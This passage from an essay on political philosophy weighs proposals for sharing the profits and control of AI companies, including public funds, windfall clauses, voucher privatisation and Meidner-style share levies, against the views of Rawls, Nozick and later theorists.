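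In Czechoslovakia, and then in the Czech Republic, people paid about a week's wages for a book of voucher points in 1992 and again in 1993–94. Control was concentrated from the start, because citizens handed around two thirds of their points to investment funds, some of which promised to return ten times the price of the book. Many of the largest funds belonged to banks in which the state still held large stakes, so the same bank could lend to a company and vote its shares. Some managers sold a company's assets cheaply to firms they owned, a practice that Czechs called tunnelling. The government did not set up a securities regulator until 1998.

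The Czech Republic still has some of the lowest income inequality in Europe, but wages, pensions and taxes explain that much better than the vouchers. An American with an index fund has far more protection than a Russian voucher holder had, since the companies in the fund publish audited accounts and shareholders can sue. The voucher schemes are a stronger warning for countries with weak courts.

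### What the lasting arrangements had in common

| Arrangement | Who could change the terms | Who voted the shares | What recipients could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cap | OpenAI and its investors, subject to two attorneys general | The nonprofit's board | Rely on the attorneys general |
| Alaska's dividend | The legislature, every year | The state corporation that runs the fund | Vote in state elections |
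| Norway's fund | Parliament | The central bank's fund manager | Vote in national elections |
| Russian vouchers | The president and government | Mostly company managers | Sell their shares |
| Czech vouchers | Parliament | Mostly fund managers | Sell, or vote out the government |

The two public funds have lasted longest. Both governments answered to voters before the oil money came, and both funds received the money as it was earned. Both also invested it in many companies, so no single chief executive could bargain with them. The payments were less secure than the funds. For an AI fund, this suggests putting the shares out of reach of an ordinary vote and expecting politicians to fight over the dividend.

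Someone independent must also be able to enforce the terms. Delaware's attorney general had the power to block OpenAI's first plan. Anthropic's fund, however, still answers to Anthropic's own board, and the commissioners in Senator Sanders's proposal would depend on the President and the Senate for their seats. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), Kalash proposes keeping public stakes in a separate fund with capped or suspended votes, to reduce the conflict of interest. But a fund without votes could not stop directors from issuing new shares to themselves, so it would need a contract, enforceable in court, that forbids this.

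Free Systems quotes a proposal that AI companies commit now to sharing profits if measured unemployment rises far enough. Huang and Manning warn that by then the companies might be strong enough to refuse. An independent trustee could prevent this by holding company shares from the start and releasing them when unemployment passed the agreed level.

None of these cases shows what happens when a state no longer needs most people's work. Norway and Alaska still needed workers, and so did Russia when its vouchers failed. Better evidence could come from places where company profits are replacing wages as the source of public money. Ireland already collects more than a quarter of its taxes from company profits. If spending on schools and health held up in such places even when voters had little bargaining power beyond their votes, the oil comparison would look too gloomy. Earlier tests will be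 whether Anthropic's board adds to its fund as the share price rises, and whether OpenAI honours its obligation under the foundation's warrant if the company's value reaches the milestone.

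## Which proposals are patterns and which could be fair institutions

An arrangement can last for a century and still be unfair. Nozick would ask whether anybody had taken something from its owner, and Rawls whether the rules kept people's chances roughly fair over time. Four questions help place each proposal between these two views.

- Does it fix how much somebody must end up with, or does it set the terms on which people own and produce, and accept whatever follows? Nozick's complaint about patterns is strongest against a fixed share.
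- Does a public rule settle the matter in advance, or does somebody decide along the way? Rawls defended taxes partly because people can plan around them.
- Does it spread control over companies as well as income? Rawls objected to the welfare state because a small class still runs the economy.
- Does it work continuously or once? Rawls thought fair conditions decay unless something restores them, as the yearly draft does in basketball.

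| Proposal | Share or terms | Rule or discretion | Spreads control? | Continuous or once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Share of one firm's profit | Rule, for firms that sign | No | Every year above the threshold |
| Anthropic's fund | Share of one company | Board's discretion | No | Once, with optional additions |
| Tax on capital or AI use, paid out equally | Terms | Rule | No | Every year |
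| Sanders bill | Half of each AI company | Rule, but sudden for existing owners | Yes, to seven commissioners | Once, then matches new shares |
| Single grant of shares to everyone | Share, at the start only | Depends on the giver | Only while people keep them | Once |
| Endowment for each new adult, funded by inheritance tax | Terms | Rule | Yes | Every generation |
| Permanent fund with a fixed payout rule | Terms | Rule, if lawmakers cannot override it | Depends on who votes the shares | Every year |
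| Public compute or a public AI model | Terms | Depends on who allocates it | Partly | While funding lasts |
| Private ownership with ordinary taxes | Terms | Rule | No | Every year |

The endowment funded by inheritance tax does best, though it has the least to do with AI. It would also be slow to raise money, since a founder who is 40 today may live another fifty years. Several of the other entries are open to dispute, especially the one for the windfall clause.

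### Is a windfall clause a pattern?

A windfall clause looks patterned because a firm's payment depends only on its profit. A firm that earned $2 trillion by curing cancer and a firm that earned it by crushing its rivals would each owe about $171 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues also defend the clause partly by the result it is meant to achieve, calling it a credible commitment to prevent extreme inequality.

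But Chamberlain's income also depended on an outcome, since it rose with the size of the crowd. Nozick had no objection because everyone involved had agreed. A windfall clause is the same sort of agreement. The firm promises part of its future profit, the recipients become entitled to it by transfer, and anyone who buys shares afterwards can read the promise first. A pattern in Nozick's sense is a principle for judging everybody's holdings, and a firm can sign a contract without accepting any such principle. Only shareholders who opposed signing have a complaint, and they had bought into a company whose directors may make such decisions.

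O'Keefe and colleagues also describe the clause as a kind of "unemployability insurance" for someone who loses her job to automation. This is a better defence than the one about inequality, because insurance is fair when people settle the terms before they know who will need it. However, she has no right to a payment unless the contract or the distributor's rules give her one.

If a legislature imposed the same brackets on every company, the sums owed would not change, but Nozick would now object. Rawls would be more favourable, because a law binds every company, including those that would never have signed a windfall clause.

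*Democratising AI* (2023) proposes a windfall clause as a middle way in case taxes cannot cope with monopoly profits. The political scientist Markus Furendal, in *Collective ownership of AI* (2024), expects the clause to remain an empty promise, given how OpenAI has retreated from its early ideals. His doubt seems better founded, since a company powerful enough to avoid taxes could probably avoid its obligations under a contract too.

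### Transfers inside a fair system

Huang and Manning contrast a society of participants with a society of dependents who live on transfers. Rawls's own scheme had room for both ownership and transfers. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, divided the government's economic work into functions that he called branches:

- The allocation branch keeps markets competitive and corrects prices that leave out costs to other people.
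- The stabilisation branch aims for reasonably full employment.
- The transfer branch guarantees a minimum income, for example through family allowances or a tax system that tops up low earnings.
- The distribution branch taxes inheritances and gifts to spread property, and raises the revenue that the other branches need.

Rawls argued that transfers have to meet people's needs because market income depends on what they can sell, not on what they need. Once everyone had a suitable minimum, he thought, market prices might fairly determine the rest of their income. He judged the minimum by the difference principle, which requires the poorest people's combined wages and transfers to be as high as possible over the long run. A basic income can therefore be part of a fair system, but Rawls objected to relying on transfers while leaving ownership concentrated.

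AI could strain that scheme. With the 30% capital tax in the earlier example, transfers provide 55% of the income of the bottom 90% when wages are a fifth of output, and would provide 73% if wages fell to a twentieth. Rawls meant the transfer branch to support people who mostly lived on their earnings, but it would become the main source of income for nearly everyone.

It would also leave most people without much power. O'Neill, in *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy*, imagines a society in which a small elite makes every investment decision, and so decides which jobs exist and how others work, while the state equalises incomes afterwards. In an AI economy, the elite would also decide whose job to automate next. O'Neill adds that people who live on such payments may come to see themselves as passive and lose some of their self-respect.

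O'Neill thinks, though, that Rawls drew the contrast with the welfare state too sharply. A property-owning democracy would still need public health care and disability payments, because nobody knows at the start of life who will fall ill. Sweden's welfare state spread skills through its schools, so real welfare states already do some of what Rawls wanted. They could also tax inheritances heavily and limit political donations, which might protect equal opportunity and political equality without spreading the ownership of companies. O'Neill concludes that the difference principle is the best reason to spread ownership, once power and self-respect are counted among the goods the poorest should have more of. Narveson (2017) goes further in *‘Property-Owning Democracy’? ‘Liberal Socialism’?*, arguing that Rawls's requirements, properly clarified, favour a capitalist welfare state.

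Much depends on whether laws can keep wealth out of politics. Furendal describes a kind of power that limits on donations do not reduce. A company that can build its data centres abroad may not need to lobby, because politicians who want the jobs will drop a tax before it comes to a vote. He concludes that this calls for changing who owns the companies, since redistributing the money would not stop them from threatening to build elsewhere. But a public fund that depends on dividends has the same reason as any other owner to prefer the cheaper site, unless its rules require its managers to put something else first.

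Furendal also thinks people would accept a dividend more readily than a welfare benefit, because they would collect it as owners. He may be right, but the fund he has in mind would require companies to hand over part of their profits as shares, and company owners who call a tax expropriation would probably call this expropriation too.

### A single grant or a standing rule

If the state gave everyone equal shares once and then left people alone, free exchange would undo the equality, as in the Chamberlain example. Suppose 100 people receive equal shares, and every year 90 of them sell 5% of what they have left to the other ten at a fair price. After twenty years the 90 hold 32% of the shares, and after fifty years they hold 7%. Nozick would call this just. Anyone who wanted to keep the shares equal would have to ban the sales or hand out shares again.

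Now suppose a tax on the estates of the ten takes 1% of all the shares each year, and the state divides them equally among the 100. After fifty years, the 90 hold 24%, and their holding never falls below 18%. The tax does not restore equality, but it keeps their holding from shrinking almost to nothing, without cancelling any sales. Rawls meant inheritance taxes to work gradually, as this one does. He gave no figure for how much concentration is too much, and left it to "political judgment guided by theory, good sense, and plain hunch".

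The law professors Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed giving every young adult $80,000. O'Neill calls this a "starting gate" scheme. Each person receives the money only once, and capital can concentrate again within the same generation. The plan would still do more than Musk's gift of SpaceX shares, which goes to today's children and gives nothing to a child born in 2040.

A yearly levy can transfer ownership gradually. In the 1970s, as Minns explains in *The Social Ownership of Capital*, the Swedish trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that companies over a certain size issue new shares each year worth about 20% of their profits. The shares would go to funds that employees controlled through their unions, and the money would stay in the business. A company worth ten times its yearly profit would issue new shares worth 2% of its value each year, so the funds would own half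 of it after 35 years, whereas Senator Sanders's bill would take half at once.

Meidner's plan would transfer little ownership of today's AI laboratories. On a profit of $7 billion, Anthropic would issue shares worth $1.4 billion, or roughly 0.1% of its value. At that rate, the fund would need several centuries to own half the company.

O'Neill and Furendal (2022), in *Work, Justice, and Collective Capital Institutions*, want to revive such funds because they would spread both profits and power over companies. They also argue that collective funds would do more than private holdings to develop the sense of justice that keeps a fair society stable. Sweden adopted a much weaker version in the 1980s and abolished it within a decade. This is some evidence against the stability claim, though the funds were small and had little time to change attitudes.

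A permanent public fund deals with the Chamberlain problem differently, because citizens cannot sell their place in it. Someone who spends her whole dividend on basketball tickets will receive another next year. *James Meade, public ownership, and the idea of a citizens' trust* (O'Neill and White, 2019) traces how Meade developed the idea of a publicly owned fund that pays every citizen. Meade doubted that the state should run particular companies, and wanted the public to receive the income while others handled the management. openDemocracy reports that he called this approach "Topsy Turvy Nationalization". Ordinary nationalisation put governments in charge of industries, while compensation to the old owners used up much of the income.

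Such a fund could count as one of Rawls's background institutions if it collected and paid out money under rules that people knew when they made their plans. A formula that lawmakers may ignore, like Alaska's, would not be enough. Meade's version would still leave control of companies with the people who already have it, so it would need other laws alongside it.

A rule that the public must always own 30% of every company is closer to a pattern, since the state would have to collect more shares whenever a company issued new ones. But it would fix only the split between public and private owners, not how much each individual owned. Nozick would still object to the state collecting these shares. Rawls could accept the rule as one of the terms of doing business, provided founders knew about it before they started.

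### Who owns and who decides

Some plans for AI are closer to what Rawls called liberal socialism than to property-owning democracy. Under liberal socialism, society owns the means of production, but people choose their own jobs and no central planner directs the economy. Huang and Manning write that Rawls ranked property-owning democracy above every kind of socialism, but Rawls left the choice between it and liberal socialism to each country.

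O'Neill (2022) argues in *Social Justice and Economic Systems* that this choice mixes up who owns companies with who makes decisions inside them. Rawls wrote that liberal socialism spreads economic power among firms, for example by letting workers elect their managers. But a firm whose workers elect their managers can still be a monopoly, and workers can also have a say in a privately owned company. Separating ownership from decision-making gives four systems, and plans for AI fit into each.

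| | Managers decide | Workers share in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals own the shares | An account of AI shares for every citizen | The same accounts, with workers on company boards |
| Society owns the shares | Meade's public fund | A public fund, with managers whom workers elect |

O'Neill thinks having a say at work would affect people's lives more than who formally owned the shares. A citizen might receive about the same income from a private account as from a public fund, but she would notice every day whether her boss had to listen to her. He accepts that a large loss of efficiency would count against workplace democracy.

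AI could weaken this argument. If most people have no job, a say at work helps only the minority who do. An AI company with 3,000 staff might do the work of millions of people, and letting the staff elect the managers would give a small group a great deal of power. Citizens in general would then have to control the company through laws or a public fund, which brings back the conflict of interest that arises when a government both regulates companies and owns them.

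Philosophers also dispute whether Rawls was right to leave the choice open. In a book reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Alan Thomas defends property-owning democracy against both liberal socialism and an idealised welfare state. In *The Demands of Democratic Ownership* (2017), he replies to an argument that Rawls's principles require socialism. Rawls wanted the political liberties, such as the vote, to be worth roughly the same to rich and poor. The case for socialism is stronger if that guarantee covers every liberty, because almost any large private fortune then looks suspect. Thomas questions whether the guarantee should extend that far.

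### Whose institutions?

Rawls objected to letting a child's prospects depend on the class she was born into. Critics such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge asked why her country of birth should be any different, since she did not choose that either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, many commentators saw this as an internal tension in Rawls's theory.

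In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls held that well-off societies must assist those whose conditions prevent them from having a just or decent government. The duty ends once a society can manage its own affairs, however large the remaining gap in income. He imagined two countries that start out equally rich. One saves and industrialises, while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax it for the benefit of the second. Under a principle of global equality, as Simon Drew summarises the point in a talk, such taxes would continue for as long as any gap remained.

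Beitz replied that peoples are not responsible for their choices in the way individuals are. A girl born in the leisurely country did not vote on its savings rate thirty years earlier. Pogge objected that Rawls overlooked how far global economic institutions keep poor countries poor. Rawls said his critics were concerned with the well-being of individuals rather than the justice of societies. *Global Justice and Domestic Institutions* calls this misleading, because the critics also care about justice but apply it to the whole system of global cooperation.

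Rawls's example suits some countries better than others. Singapore saved for decades and bought part of Anthropic, and an equally rich country that had spent its money would have a weak claim on Singapore's gains. Malawi never had that choice. Rawls also worked out his principles for an imagined society closed to the rest of the world, but AI crosses borders. An American company can train a model on text from many countries, run it on chips made in Taiwan and sell it to a call centre in Manila. If those dealings help determine who is poor, the case for applying principles of justice to them is strong, even if nobody can say exactly how demanding the principles should be.

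A national fund and a global windfall clause would divide the same profits differently. Suppose an AI company earns $2 trillion, pays 21% in tax and distributes the rest. An American fund with 5% of its shares would receive $79 billion, or about $232 per American, and people abroad would receive nothing. Under the illustrative clause, the company would give away $171 billion, or about $21 per person worldwide. If the distributor paid only the poorest billion people, each would receive $171, which would matter far more to them than $232 would to most Americans.

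The clause would still be a gift. Pogge (2004), in *“Assisting” the global poor*, argues that people in rich countries are seriously mistaken to discuss what they owe the poor mainly as donations and transfers. He says they should look at the rules they impose on everyone, which for AI would include patents, trade agreements and the treaties that decide where a company pays tax. A firm could sign a generous clause while lobbying for a treaty that stopped poor countries from taxing it.

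Pogge has also proposed a global resources dividend, under which countries would owe the world's poor a small part of the value of the natural resources they use or sell. He suggested a total of around 1% of world output, which would now be $1.2 trillion a year. A windfall clause would not raise that much until a single firm earned about $7 trillion. The dividend would be a public rule that applies every year, but nearly every government would have to agree to it, and no world authority could collect it from those that refused.

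A country can tax AI services sold to its residents without relying on a company's generosity or a global treaty, but Malawi would raise little that way because few of its people can afford the services.
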